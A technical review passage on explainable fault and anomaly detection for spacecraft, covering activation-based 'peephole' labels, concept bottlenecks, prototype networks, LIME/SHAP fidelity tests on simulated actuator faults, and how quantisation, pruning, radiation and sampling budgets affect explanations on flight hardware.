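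OnAIR has run in orbit on a computer attached to the International Space Station. For four days, it applied a Kalman filter to 40 telemetry values every four seconds. The filter predicts each measurement from earlier ones and corrects itself as new readings arrive. The 100 MHz processor could handle this, although James Marshall, one of the engineers, told SpaceNews that performance was slow and that the Python libraries it needed were difficult to adapt. The filter's residuals, the differences between predicted and measured values, were saved to a file for teams on the ground. The test showed that OnAIR could process live telemetry, but it did not include fault diagnosis.

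NASA has selected PiLogic, a Californian company, for a six-month award to develop an onboard diagnosis system called Manifest, according to *NASA Selects PiLogic to Advance Spacecraft Fault Detection with Exact AI*, a Los Angeles Times article based on information from the company. PiLogic claims that its method gives each diagnosis a probability, follows failures from one subsystem to another and flags failures that nobody predicted. The article includes no accuracy figures, running times or flight results to support these claims.

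The claim about unpredicted failures is plausible in a limited sense. If no state in a probabilistic model makes the readings likely, $F$ is very small, and the software can report that something unfamiliar has happened, but it can't name a cause that the model doesn't contain. The award covers power, thermal management and attitude control, so PiLogic will have to model two of the subsystems that the EO-1 team left out.

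## Can an explanation be read from a neural network's internal activations?

Model-based diagnosis can identify a physical cause, but engineers first have to describe every component. A neural network can learn normal behaviour from telemetry alone. However, it usually outputs a single anomaly score, which gives an operator little to act on. To produce that score, the network computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. In April 2026, Capelli and colleagues, from the University of Bologna, Thales Alenia Space and ESA, published a method that turns one layer's activations into a "peephole", their term for a short list of labels with a probability for each.

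### From activations to labels

The method works on a dense layer, in which each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. If $x$ is the layer's input and $A$ contains its weights and biases, the layer multiplies $A$ by $x$ with a 1 added at the end. A singular value decomposition splits $A$ into three matrices, one of which gives a shorter description of the input:

$$A = P\,\Sigma\,Q^\top, \qquad v = Q'^\top \begin{bmatrix} x \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

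Each column of $Q$ is a direction, meaning a mix of the inputs, and $\Sigma$ lists how strongly the layer responds to each direction. The method keeps the 50 strongest directions, $Q'$, and measures how far the current input extends along each, which gives a list of 50 numbers, $v$.

The layer in the test has 256 outputs, so it can respond to up to 256 directions. The method discards about 200 of them. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples, Adversarial Attacks* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on image classifiers, shows that this choice of directions preserves the layer's output best when the inputs are random. Real activations aren't random, and a fault might change them mainly along a discarded direction. The detector could then raise an alarm that the peephole describes badly.

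The next step compares $v$ with 50 clusters, which are regions where earlier data tended to gather. Each cluster is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with a centre $\mu_j$, a covariance matrix $K_j$ that describes its shape, and a weight $\phi_j$ for its share of the data. With $\kappa = 50$ dimensions, the formulas are

$$\gamma_j(v) = \frac{\phi_j}{\sqrt{(2\pi)^{\kappa}\det K_j}}\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}(v-\mu_j)^\top K_j^{-1}(v-\mu_j)}, \qquad d_j = \frac{\gamma_j(v)}{\sum_k \gamma_k(v)}$$

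Here $d_j$ is the membership of $v$ in cluster $j$, and the 50 memberships add up to 1.

A table of observed frequencies then converts clusters into labels. Engineers run examples with known labels through the network and count $u_{ij}$, the number of examples with label $i$ that fall into cluster $j$. The peephole $p$ is

$$U_{ij} = \frac{u_{ij}}{\sum_k u_{kj}}, \qquad p = U d$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two clusters and two labels. Of the examples in cluster A, 80 per cent were constant offsets and 20 per cent were sudden steps. In cluster B, 10 per cent were offsets and 90 per cent were steps. If a new alarm has a membership of 0.7 in A and 0.3 in B, the peephole assigns 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59 to an offset and the remaining 0.41 to a step.

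These values depend on the mix of examples. The team used equal numbers of each type of anomaly, but some faults are much more common than others on a satellite. Unless engineers correct for this, 0.59 is not the probability that the satellite has an offset fault.

### A test on four reaction wheels

The team used recorded telemetry from four reaction wheels on an ESA Earth observation mission. Each wheel has four series of measurements, so there are 16 in total. An autoencoder with about two million parameters learned to reproduce windows of 16 readings from all 16 series, using 850,000 samples of normal data. To create faults with known labels, the team altered normal windows in five ways:

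| Label | Change to the signal |
|---|---|
| Noise | random fluctuations in every reading |
| Offset | the same amount added to or subtracted from every reading |
| Impulse | a spike in one reading |
| Spectral alteration | a random rotation that mixes the readings in the window |
| Step | an offset in only the first or last eight readings |

The autoencoder detected these faults almost perfectly, as measured by AUC, the probability that a faulty window gets a higher anomaly score than a normal one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). AUC was 1 for every fault type, whether the fault affected all 16 series or only one wheel, except for offsets on one wheel, where it was 0.97.

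However, the faults were large, with each disturbance as strong as the signal. Capelli and colleagues call the test challenging, but a bearing that wears out over several days starts with a much smaller change, and 16 readings may be too few to show the trend. The team set the alarm threshold so that fewer than one in 1,000 normal windows would trigger it. At Hera's rate of one reading every 16 seconds, with no overlap between windows, this would allow about one false alarm every three days.

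Recovering the labels was harder than detecting the faults. When a fault affected all the series, the peepholes mostly separated the five types, although spectral alterations partly overlapped with noise and steps. When only one wheel was faulty, the types were less distinct. Noise overlapped with spectral alterations, and offsets overlapped with steps, which is understandable because a step is an offset that covers half the window.

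The peepholes were much less reliable at identifying the faulty wheel. They located noise and impulses on all four wheels, but for offsets, steps and spectral alterations they were strongly biased towards the first wheel. An operator who trusted a biased identification might switch off a healthy wheel and leave the faulty one running.

Capelli and colleagues attribute the bias to the autoencoder and present its discovery as a benefit of the method. That may be right, but the test can't rule out the peephole itself as the source. The projection might have discarded the directions that distinguish the other three wheels, or the clusters might have merged those wheels. Repeating the test with all 256 directions would help separate these possibilities.

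The autoencoder reproduces all 16 series, so a simpler way to look for the faulty wheel is to add up the squared errors for each wheel and pick the one with the largest total. This takes only 256 multiplications. It can also fail, because the autoencoder mixes the series and an error in one can spread to others. The paper doesn't compare peepholes with this method, so it's unclear whether they locate faults any better.

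The team also shows one real anomaly, which experts had identified in the test data. The peepholes indicated an offset or a step, which matches the shape of the telemetry. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and the label describes the signal rather than its cause. Labels such as "worn bearing" would be more useful, but the frequency table would need many examples of worn bearings.

### Is the extra cost really marginal?

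The paper states that peepholes require only a marginal increase in computing resources, but it reports no measurements on flight hardware. As a rough check, the full covariance matrices for 50 clusters in 50 dimensions contain 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 numbers. Storing them at 32 bits each takes 0.5 MB, and computing the cluster memberships takes about 125,000 multiplications.

The projection needs memory and computation too. The paper doesn't give the length of the layer's input, so the table uses an estimate of about 3,800 numbers, based on the autoencoder's size and assuming that the encoder and decoder each have about a million parameters.

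| Part | Multiplications | Memory at 32 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Projection onto 50 directions | about 190,000 | about 0.76 MB |
| Membership in 50 clusters | about 125,000 | about 0.5 MB |
| Conversion to five labels | 250 | 1 kB |
| The autoencoder, for comparison | at least 2 million | about 8 MB |

By this estimate, a peephole adds at most about 16 per cent to the computation of one forward pass and to the memory. The satellite computes it only after an alarm, so the average load hardly changes. With a thousand passes, LIME would take several thousand times as much computation as a peephole. The claim that a peephole adds little overhead is therefore plausible for a computer that can already run the autoencoder.

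Small chips don't have enough memory to compute such an explanation. On the MSP432 microcontroller, the covariance matrices alone would take nearly eight times the 64 kB of working memory. Speed is less of a problem, since computing the memberships would take about 26 ms at 48 MHz if each multiplication took ten clock cycles. The XQR5VFX130 FPGA has about 1.3 MB of on-chip memory. The covariance matrices would fill nearly 40 per cent of that, and adding the projection would fill almost all of it. The autoencoder wouldn't fit on either chip even at 8 bits per parameter, so it would need attached memory.

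Some satellites have much tighter storage limits. *Lightweight Cloud Masking Models for On-Board Inference in Hyperspectral Imaging* (2025) describes hardware on HYPSO-1 that can store about 8,000 four-byte parameters. A network with 4,563 parameters has run on it in orbit, but the covariance matrices alone would need about 15 times the available storage.

Engineers could reduce the covariance matrices from 0.5 MB to about 0.26 MB without losing information by storing only half of each one, because the matrices are symmetric. Storing only the diagonals would take 10 kB, but the clusters would fit the data less closely, and they would have to check whether the labels became less accurate.

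The only timings come from the 2025 work on images, in which Capelli and colleagues ran a similar procedure on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU. Analysing 13 layers of the image classifier VGG16 added 2.82 times the duration of a forward pass, or about 22 per cent of a pass per layer. Analysing 25 layers of another classifier, ViT-B/16, added 0.95 times the duration of a pass, or about 4 per cent per layer. The projection accounted for roughly 90 per cent of the extra time for VGG16 and 60 per cent for ViT-B/16. The estimate of 16 per cent for a single layer is in line with these per-layer figures, but a flight processor handles memory very differently from an H100.

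### Faults outside the label set

The label probabilities in a peephole always add up to 1, even if none of the labels fits. Suppose a current sensor freezes and keeps repeating one value. None of the five labels describes this fault, but the method might still report an offset. The alarm doesn't have this limitation, because the autoencoder learned only normal behaviour and can respond to any departure from it. An operator could therefore receive a correct alarm with a misleading label.

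The label can look more certain when the fault is stranger. Take two clusters in one dimension, centred on 0 and 4, with equal weights and a spread of 1. A point at 3 is close to the second centre and has 98 per cent membership in that cluster. A point at 20 is 16 times the spread away from the nearest centre and doesn't belong with either cluster, yet its membership in the second exceeds 99.99 per cent. Both values of $\gamma$ are tiny for this point, but dividing by their sum removes that information.

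The satellite could send the operator that sum along with the peephole. A very small value would mean that the activations don't resemble any cluster, much as a very small $F$ in a Bayesian network means that the readings are unfamiliar. The sum would be useful as a warning only if the clusters covered known faults as well as normal data, because otherwise it could be small for every fault, familiar or not.

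Comparing several layers is another way to find unfamiliar inputs. In the 2025 work, the program estimates the label from each layer and compares the pattern of these estimates with the typical pattern for the network's final answer. A poor match suggests that the answer is unreliable. Capelli and colleagues tested this on networks trained to sort small photographs into 100 classes, using pictures of house numbers and places as unfamiliar inputs. The AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.90.

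With the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of the familiar images that the network classified correctly, the program also accepted 34 to 46 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. The network's highest output probability, which takes almost no extra computation, detected unfamiliar images nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.90. An autoencoder used for telemetry has no such output, so comparing layers might be more useful there, but the test covered only images.

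An "unknown" label would not solve the problem as Livingstone's "unknown" mode did, because the frequency table is built from counts and there are no examples of unforeseen faults to count. Once engineers have identified a new fault, though, they can add it to the table without retraining the autoencoder. A table with six labels and 50 clusters has 300 numbers and takes 1.2 kB to upload. If the new fault falls into the same clusters as an old one, the peephole will still fail to distinguish them.

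### Concept bottlenecks

Peepholes add labels to a finished network. A concept bottleneck instead makes the network use readable quantities to reach its decision. One part, $g$, turns the input into scores for concepts that people can name, and a simple second part, $f$, computes the answer from those scores:

$$c = g(x), \qquad y = f(c)$$

For a satellite image, the concepts might include lane markings, slip roads and natural vegetation, and the answer might be "highway". An operator can see which concepts supported the answer, correct a wrong concept score and recalculate the answer.

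Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, tested this design on several sets of images. They computed the concept scores with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and combined the scores using curves derived from decision trees. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images with ten types of land use, shortening the explanations reduced accuracy considerably, from 90.0 per cent with ten concepts per class to 86.4 per cent with five and 81.2 per cent with three.

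The method can also reduce the data a satellite has to transmit. It finds a minimal set of concepts whose scores are enough to produce the same answer, whatever the other concepts' scores are. For one highway image, four of the seven concepts in the explanation were enough. A satellite could send those four scores in a few bytes.

A concept score can carry information that its name doesn't suggest, which researchers call leakage. Readable concept names therefore don't guarantee that the model's reasoning can be understood. In a common version of the design, which adds up weighted scores, "streetlights and road signs" made the answer "Sea & Lake" more likely. When Bénard and colleagues planted irrelevant concepts that contained leaked information, this version selected about half of them on EuroSAT, while their own version selected almost none. They acknowledge that another form of leakage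 can still occur, in which a score contains information that isn't in the list of concepts.

The size of CLIP's image encoder is the main obstacle to flying this design. The concept descriptions don't change, so ground computers can convert them in advance, but the satellite would still have to run the image encoder. Even its smaller versions have tens of millions of parameters, many times more than the wheel autoencoder.

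*Aperture* (Mondal, Batra and Mall, 2026) avoids training altogether by using a far larger model. The program prompts a general-purpose model with a yes-or-no question about whether each concept is visible, and uses the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the score. It also zooms in, because a chimney can occupy less than 0.4 per cent of an image of a power plant. On 800 images of industrial sites in three countries, the method beat the best earlier training-free methods by more than 10 percentage points on F1, averaged over the classes. Engineers can add new concepts without retraining. For now, though, the method is suited to use on the ground, because every image requires many queries to a large model. One of those tested, Gemma-4-31B, has 31 billion parameters, which at one byte each would take up about 120 times the working memory of the Perseverance rover's computer.

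A concept bottleneck for telemetry could work without a large model. Short formulas, like the residuals in the Delfi Twin detector, can compute concepts such as "current above the expected value" or "no turn under way". A small final layer could then combine these concepts across the four wheels. Such a system would be close to an interpretable detector, and its accuracy would depend on whether engineers chose the right concepts.

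### Prototype networks

A prototype network explains its answer by pointing to similar examples. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) divides the design into three parts: a backbone that turns an image into activations, a layer that compares them with stored prototypes, and a final layer that adds up the weighted similarities. If $z$ is the activations at one place in the image, $p$ is a prototype and $\epsilon$ is a very small constant, one common measure of similarity is

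$$s = \log\left(\frac{\lVert z-p\rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z-p\rVert^2 + \epsilon}\right)$$

A squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of about 0.69, and a squared distance of 10 gives about 0.10. Training ties each prototype to a patch of a real training image, so a person can look at the patch used to reach the answer.

*Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (Narayanan and Bergen, 2026) presents a prototype-based network for EuroSAT images, which have 13 spectral bands. The network has four prototypes per band for each of the ten classes, or 520 in total. In one image of a river, the largest contribution came from a similar patch in a short-wave infrared band, where water tends to stand out, and was nearly twice as large as the next.

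The table compares their accuracy figures with those of Bénard and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the networks and the ways of measuring accuracy differ.

| Design | Accuracy on EuroSAT |
|---|---|
| Standard network | 94.5% |
| Prototypes shared across bands | 93.2% |
| Separate prototypes for each band | 92.6% |
| Separate prototypes added to a trained network, with further training | 91.7% |
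| Separate prototypes added to a trained network, left unchanged | 87.0% |
| Concept bottleneck, ten concepts per class | 90.0% |
| Concept bottleneck, three concepts per class | 81.2% |

A network built around prototypes loses only one or two percentage points, but adding prototypes to a finished network that engineers can't change loses 7.5 points. The larger loss matters if a team has already tested its detector for flight and doesn't want to repeat the work. Peepholes avoid this loss because they don't change the detector's output.

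The prototypes and the final layer's weights would fit easily on the XQR5VFX130 but not within HYPSO-1's limit of 8,000 parameters. Each prototype has 64 numbers, so the 520 prototypes and the weights come to 38,480 numbers, or about 154 kB at 32 bits. Comparing the prototypes with one image takes about 133,000 multiplications, roughly as many as the peephole's clusters need. These figures are calculated from the published design, not measured. The backbone also has to run once for each of the 13 bands.

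The explanations also suit a low-bandwidth downlink. The training images can stay on the ground, so the satellite needs to send only the ID number and contribution of each best-matching prototype. An operator can then look up the training images and compare them with the satellite's image, if the satellite has sent it.

Two images can produce similar activations even if they look different to a person. In a test with handwritten digits, the prototype that most often scored highest for the digit 8 came from a picture of a 2. The one for 5 was a blank area. The blank made sense because the position of the digits was part of the puzzle, but an operator might not have guessed that.

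Narayanan and Bergen's separate prototypes could also work for telemetry, with one set for each sensor instead of each spectral band. An alarm might then show that wheel 3's current resembles a recorded case of bearing wear, while its temperature resembles normal data. The final layer would still assign one of the known classes, so it could mislabel an unfamiliar fault. But because the similarities don't have to add up to 1, they can all be low, and the operator can then see that nothing in the library is a good match.

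## How faithful are explanations that are cheap enough to fly?

A flight computer may have the resources for a peephole, a heatmap or a few hundred forward passes, but an operator also needs to know how far to trust the result.

### Tests of fidelity

A deletion test checks how faithfully an explanation ranks a detector's inputs. A program replaces the inputs with neutral values one at a time, from highest ranked to lowest, and records the detector's output after each step. If the ranking is faithful, the output falls quickly, so the area under its curve is small.

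Suppose a wheel detector with five inputs gives an alarm score of 0.90, mainly because of the current (the numbers are invented).

| Inputs replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current ranked first | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Current ranked last | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

An insertion test instead starts with neutral values and restores the measured ones in order of rank, so a larger area is better.

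Both tests can mislead if the altered inputs are unlike anything in the training data. For example, high wheel torque with normal current is physically impossible, and a network may respond oddly to that combination. Replacing related measurements together reduces the problem.

Another test replaces the model's trained weights with random ones and generates the explanation again. If the explanation hardly changes, it does not describe the model's behaviour, a principle stated in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019). For example, a method that always ranked the current as the most important input because it fluctuates most would fail. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because an explanation can change with the weights and still be wrong.

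Engineers can also compare sampled estimates of Shapley values with the exact values, which can be computed for decision trees and for networks with few enough inputs to test every subset. This comparison measures only sampling error, so it would not reveal a poor choice of "normal" values.

None of these tests measures diagnostic accuracy. A network could mistake cold lubricant for a failing bearing and its explanation could still pass them all, so engineers also need faults with known causes, which they usually have to simulate.

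### Simulated faults with known causes

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Explainable Machine Learning for Spacecraft Actuator Fault Detection* (2026), Narayan and Martin compared LIME and SHAP explanations with the known causes of simulated faults. They used Basilisk, a program that simulates spacecraft motion, to model a spacecraft with six thrusters and three reaction wheels. In each faulty run, the wheel or thrusters on one axis delivered only a fraction of the commanded torque or force for a limited time.

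The simpler scenario was slewing, in which the spacecraft turns to a set direction and holds it against a small constant torque. In the rendezvous scenario, it approaches an inactive target from 100 metres away and tries to stop one metre from it. Some rendezvous tests used the same starting conditions in every run, and others used random ones.

Narayan and Martin trained a random forest on 15 runs and tested it on another, repeating this for 1,000 faulty test runs in each scenario. They applied LIME and SHAP only to the readings that the forest correctly flagged, and averaged the methods' scores over each run. The correct inputs were the command to the faulty part and the part's actual output, because the fault is a gap between the two.

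| Scenario | LIME, correct input first | SHAP, correct input first | LIME, in top three | SHAP, in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slewing | 45% | 41% | not stated | not stated |
| Rendezvous, fixed start | 36% | 49% | 73% | 82% |
| Rendezvous, random start | 27% | 32% | 60% | 64% |

These rates need a comparison with chance, which the study does not include. The rendezvous detectors had between 0 and 19 inputs besides the correct ones. If every number in that range was equally likely, a random ranking would put a correct input in the top three about 56 per cent of the time for a wheel fault and 65 per cent for a thruster fault. By this estimate, the explanations with fixed starts were clearly better than guessing, but those with random starts were not. The comparison depends on which inputs counted as correct. If only the faulty part's output counted, the chance rate for a wheel fault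 would be about 37 per cent.

The study also measured the cosine similarity between the explanation's scores and an ideal set, which gave the faulty part's output twice the weight of its command. The similarity is 1 if the scores are in the ideal proportions and 0 if the two sets don't overlap. Three conditions made a run harder: the faulty part kept at least half its strength, the fault began at least 250 seconds into the run, or the detector had at least ten inputs. Easy runs met at most one condition, medium runs two and hard runs all three.

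| Scenario | Measure | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slewing | LIME similarity | 0.79 | 0.84 | none |
| | SHAP similarity | 0.77 | 0.74 | none |
| | Detector's F1 | 0.66 | 0.56 | none |
| Rendezvous, fixed start | LIME similarity | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| | SHAP similarity | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| | Detector's F1 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Rendezvous, random start | LIME similarity | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
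| | SHAP similarity | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| | Detector's F1 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

Even the hard runs contain some information about the cause. An explanation that spread its scores evenly over ten inputs would have a similarity of 0.42, and the similarity would be lower with more inputs, so part of the decline from easy to hard runs comes from the larger number of inputs.

Except for LIME in the slewing scenario, the explanations got worse as the detector did. A low similarity score may therefore mean that the forest learned the wrong pattern or that the explanation misdescribed a good forest. SHAP helps to separate these errors because TreeSHAP calculates its values for a forest exactly. Sampling error cannot explain why SHAP's similarity fell to 0.50 in the hardest runs, when the detector's F1 was only 0.23. The forest is the more likely source. LIME adds its own approximation, which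 may be why it scored 0.20 below SHAP in the hard runs with fixed starts.

Narayan and Martin conclude that SHAP is more faithful to the model because its similarity followed the detector's performance more closely. The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. A deletion test on the same forests would have measured faithfulness without reference to the physical fault.

The test was also easier than flight because each forest trained on faults of the same type, and on the same axis, as the fault in its test run. In orbit, no one would know in advance which of the nine actuators would fail.

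Operators mostly want to know which part has failed, and the explanations were worse at identifying it. When only the faulty part's output counted as correct, LIME's average similarity fell from 0.67 to 0.48 and SHAP's from 0.71 to 0.54. A simple remedy would be to give the detector the difference between command and output as a single input, as a residual-based detector does. Reducing the number of redundant inputs should also help, since explanation quality was more strongly related to the number of extra inputs than to the detector's F1.

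The study ran nothing on flight hardware and reports no running times. Explaining one prediction from the random forest that Tolay timed would take about 13 seconds on a processor 100 times slower than Tolay's computer.

### Explanations of real telemetry

In an earlier study, *Explainable Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry*, Cuéllar, Santos Peñas and colleagues (2024) built a detector for two sets of telemetry from real NASA spacecraft. They first sorted the known anomalies by size, frequency and waveform, and used those properties to choose what the detector should measure. On new data, it found every anomaly, and 95.3 per cent of its alarms were correct. They then analysed why the detector had flagged particular readings, and concluded that the chosen measurements were effective.

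Wu and Keogh found that NASA's best-known telemetry recordings contain many obvious faults, so some of this success may be due to an easy test. Narayan and Martin describe the explanation step as cursory, and say that nobody had rigorously checked LIME and SHAP against known causes in safety-critical aerospace applications. Their simulations provide known causes but lack the messiness of real data. Capelli and colleagues combined known causes with real data by adding artificial faults to recorded wheel telemetry. This revealed that their peepholes favoured the first wheel.

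### When engineers shrink the network

A network often has to be made smaller before it can run on a flight computer, and this can change its explanations even when its answers stay the same. Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, quantised five image classifiers to 8 and 4 bits and compared their Grad-CAM and LIME heatmaps with those of the full-precision versions. They used two simple tasks, telling pizza from steak and bikes from bicycles. The table gives the correlation between the heatmaps, where 1 means they have the same pattern.

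| Network | Grad-CAM, 8-bit | Grad-CAM, 4-bit | LIME, 8-bit | LIME, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| VGG19 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| ResNet18 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0 changed most, and they are the kind of compact network that would suit a satellite. Rabbi and colleagues report that quantisation reduced accuracy only marginally, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the change.

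A changed explanation can still be faithful. Rabbi and colleagues also ran deletion and insertion tests, and measured fidelity as the difference between the areas under the two curves. For EfficientNet-B0's LIME heatmaps, the difference was 0.156 at full precision, 0.179 at 8 bits and 0.141 at 4 bits. The quantised network seems to have used different parts of the image, and LIME described each version about equally well. Most of the other results were about as steady, although the difference for VGG19's LIME heatmaps fell from 0.425 to 0.336 at 4 bits.

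Stability is therefore a poor guide to fidelity. DenseNet161 had the most stable LIME heatmaps, but their fidelity score was 0.110 at full precision, about a quarter of VGG19's. Rabbi and colleagues recommend DenseNet161 when explanations matter. Their results support this for Grad-CAM, where DenseNet161 had the highest fidelity score of the five networks, but not for LIME.

Some of the change in LIME's heatmaps may also be random variation between runs, which the study does not report. The study quantised only the weights. Accelerators such as the Edge TPU also use 8-bit integers for the activations, which could change the explanations further.

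Engineers should explain the exact version of the network that runs onboard, because an explanation of the original EfficientNet-B0 might be perfectly faithful to it and still describe the onboard version badly. Doing so is awkward with gradient methods, which usually need the high-precision original.

Rabbi and colleagues looked separately at images that the original network classified correctly and the quantised one did not. For these images, the average correlation between the two Grad-CAM heatmaps was negative for every network. They conclude that the errors came with a shift in the evidence the network used. But the correlation may be negative simply because there were only two classes, pizza and steak, so evidence for one counts against the other. If each heatmap explained its own network's answer, the two would tend to be opposites.

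Pruning, which removes weights, and distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, can shrink a network much further. In *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested both on VGG16, using photographs in which people had outlined the objects. They measured how well the Grad-CAM heatmaps matched the outlines, counting only the objects that each network recognised correctly. They measured overall accuracy by mean average precision, a standard score for images with several labels.

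| Network | Parameters | Overlap with outline (AUC) | Brightest point inside outline | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.22 million | 88.8 | 80.2% | 91.8 |
| Pruned, single weights | 0.53 million | 84.1 | 75.4% | 87.4 |
| Pruned, whole filters | 3.27 million | 80.0 | 75.3% | 83.8 |
| Distilled | 0.29 million | 78.7 | 67.3% | 76.9 |
| Distilled, with heatmap matching | 0.29 million | 88.1 | 79.1% | 80.9 |

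The last row shows their remedy. During training, they added a penalty for any difference between the heatmaps of the original network, $M_t$, and the small one, $M_s$:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \beta \left\lVert \frac{M_s}{\lVert M_s \rVert} - \frac{M_t}{\lVert M_t \rVert} \right\rVert$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary training error and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. All of this happens on the ground, so the small network needs no extra memory or computation in flight. The distilled network's heatmaps recovered almost completely, and its accuracy improved by four points.

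A heatmap is faithful if it shows what the network relied on, even if that doesn't match a human's outline of the object. If a compressed network recognises a bus partly by the road under it, a heatmap that highlights the road is correct. An operator would want to know about this reliance on the road, because such a network could fail when the background changes.

Light pruning can make explanations look clearer. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention* (2025), maps from integrated gradients became sharper up to about 30 per cent pruning and noisier at 50–70 per cent. *Smaller is Better* (2025) also reports clearer maps from pruned networks that recognise pedestrians and road signs. Showing that these clearer maps are also more faithful requires a test such as deletion.

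These experiments all used photographs, so the results may differ for a telemetry detector. The loss of accuracy can also be the larger problem, as it was for Koch and colleagues' quantised detector.

### When radiation changes the network

Radiation can alter a network after launch by flipping a bit in its stored weights, and the damage depends on which bit flips. If a weight of 0.5 is stored as a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping its lowest bit changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the top bit of its exponent turns it into roughly $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, so a single flip can change it by at most about half its range.

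*Fault injection analysis of Real NVP normalising flow model* (2025) describes simulated bit flips in a network that detects satellite anomalies. Flips in the mantissa, the part of the number that holds its digits, did not reduce performance. Changes from 1 to 0 generally did little harm, and changes from 0 to 1 did slightly more. The experiment measured only detection, so the effect of bit flips on explanations has to be inferred.

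LIME and sampled Shapley values rerun the damaged network, so they should give the operator a faithful explanation of its faulty calculation, even though the alarm is meaningless. Methods that store their own numbers have an additional weakness, because a bit flip in a peephole's clusters or in FastSHAP's second network could spoil the explanation of a correct alarm. A checksum of the stored weights would add only a few bytes to an evidence packet and let the operator check whether the memory was intact.

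Attributions can also help protect a network. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) proposes using them to find the most important weights and storing only those in triplicate. In what amounts to a deletion test on weights, flipping bits in the weights that the attributions ranked highest reduced accuracy more than flipping bits in the largest weights or in random ones.

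### How many passes are enough?

Sampled Shapley values offer the clearest view of how fidelity improves with computation, because researchers can calculate the exact values for some models. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, did this for XGBoost models on eight sets of data. If $\phi$ is the list of exact values and $\hat\phi$ the estimate, the relative error is

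$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat\phi - \phi \rVert}{\lVert \phi \rVert}$$

The table gives the median error for three of the models when each estimate used ten model evaluations per input.

| Data | Basic KernelSHAP | Optimised KernelSHAP | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20% | 7% | 3% |
| Health survey | 19% | 6% | 5% |
| Crime | 30% | 13% | 10% |

Much of the improvement comes from paired sampling, which tests each chosen subset of the inputs and then the inputs left out of it. In Musco and Witter's experiments, pairing cut the squared error by a factor of about four or more, which means it at least roughly halved the error. Getting the same gain from more samples would take about four times as many passes. Their own method, Leverage SHAP, also chooses subset sizes better, by sampling every size equally instead of favouring very small and very large subsets as KernelSHAP does.

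After these improvements, extra accuracy becomes expensive, because the error still falls only with the square root of the number of samples, as *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) confirms. Suppose engineers divide an image for Capuano's ship detector into 20 regions, and the error starts at 7 per cent, as it did for the income model with optimised KernelSHAP. At that detector's measured speed and energy use, the estimates are:

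| Forward passes | Time | Energy | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 11 s | 27 J | 7% |
| 800 | 44 s | 108 J | 3.5% |
| 3,200 | about 3 min | 432 J | 1.8% |
| 12,800 | about 12 min | 1,728 J | 0.9% |

The first 200 passes provide most of the useful information. The next 600 reduce the error by 3.5 percentage points, and the last 9,600 reduce it by less than one point.

Ship detection could start from a larger error. Musco and Witter found that the estimates get worse when a model is harder to approximate as a sum of separate contributions, and their tests used trees. The type of model also affects which method is best. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026), a method that beat its rivals on most of the tree models did much worse on neural networks. Engineers should therefore measure the curve on the detector they plan to fly, using few enough input groups to calculate the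 exact answer on the ground.

An operator usually needs the order of the inputs by importance more than their exact scores, and the order takes fewer model evaluations to estimate. *Decision-Value Attribution in Predict-then-Optimize Systems* (2026) tested this with eight groups of inputs, which have 256 subsets. KernelSHAP identified the most important group every time using 128 model evaluations, half as many as the exact calculation. Its rank correlation with the exact order was 0.946, so on average fewer than one of the 28 pairs of groups was in the wrong order. Getting the whole order almost exactly right took about three-quarters of the exact calculation's running time, so with this few groups a satellite might as well calculate the exact values.

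Larger sets of inputs need more samples. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) used simulated data with 25 to 100 inputs, 40 per cent of which were true factors. More samples helped to recover those factors, but results stayed lower for the larger sets than for the smaller ones. This is another reason to group related sensors before explaining an alarm.

The satellite can also determine onboard when to stop sampling. *Shapley Values* (2025) gives a formula for the error of sampled KernelSHAP values, which was already very accurate at 256 samples in the paper's example. If the current scored 0.50 and the temperature 0.20, each with an error of 0.03, further passes would be very unlikely to change the order. If the scores were 0.30 and 0.28, the satellite could continue sampling or report that it couldn't tell which was higher. Including the error estimates would add only a few bytes to the evidence packet.

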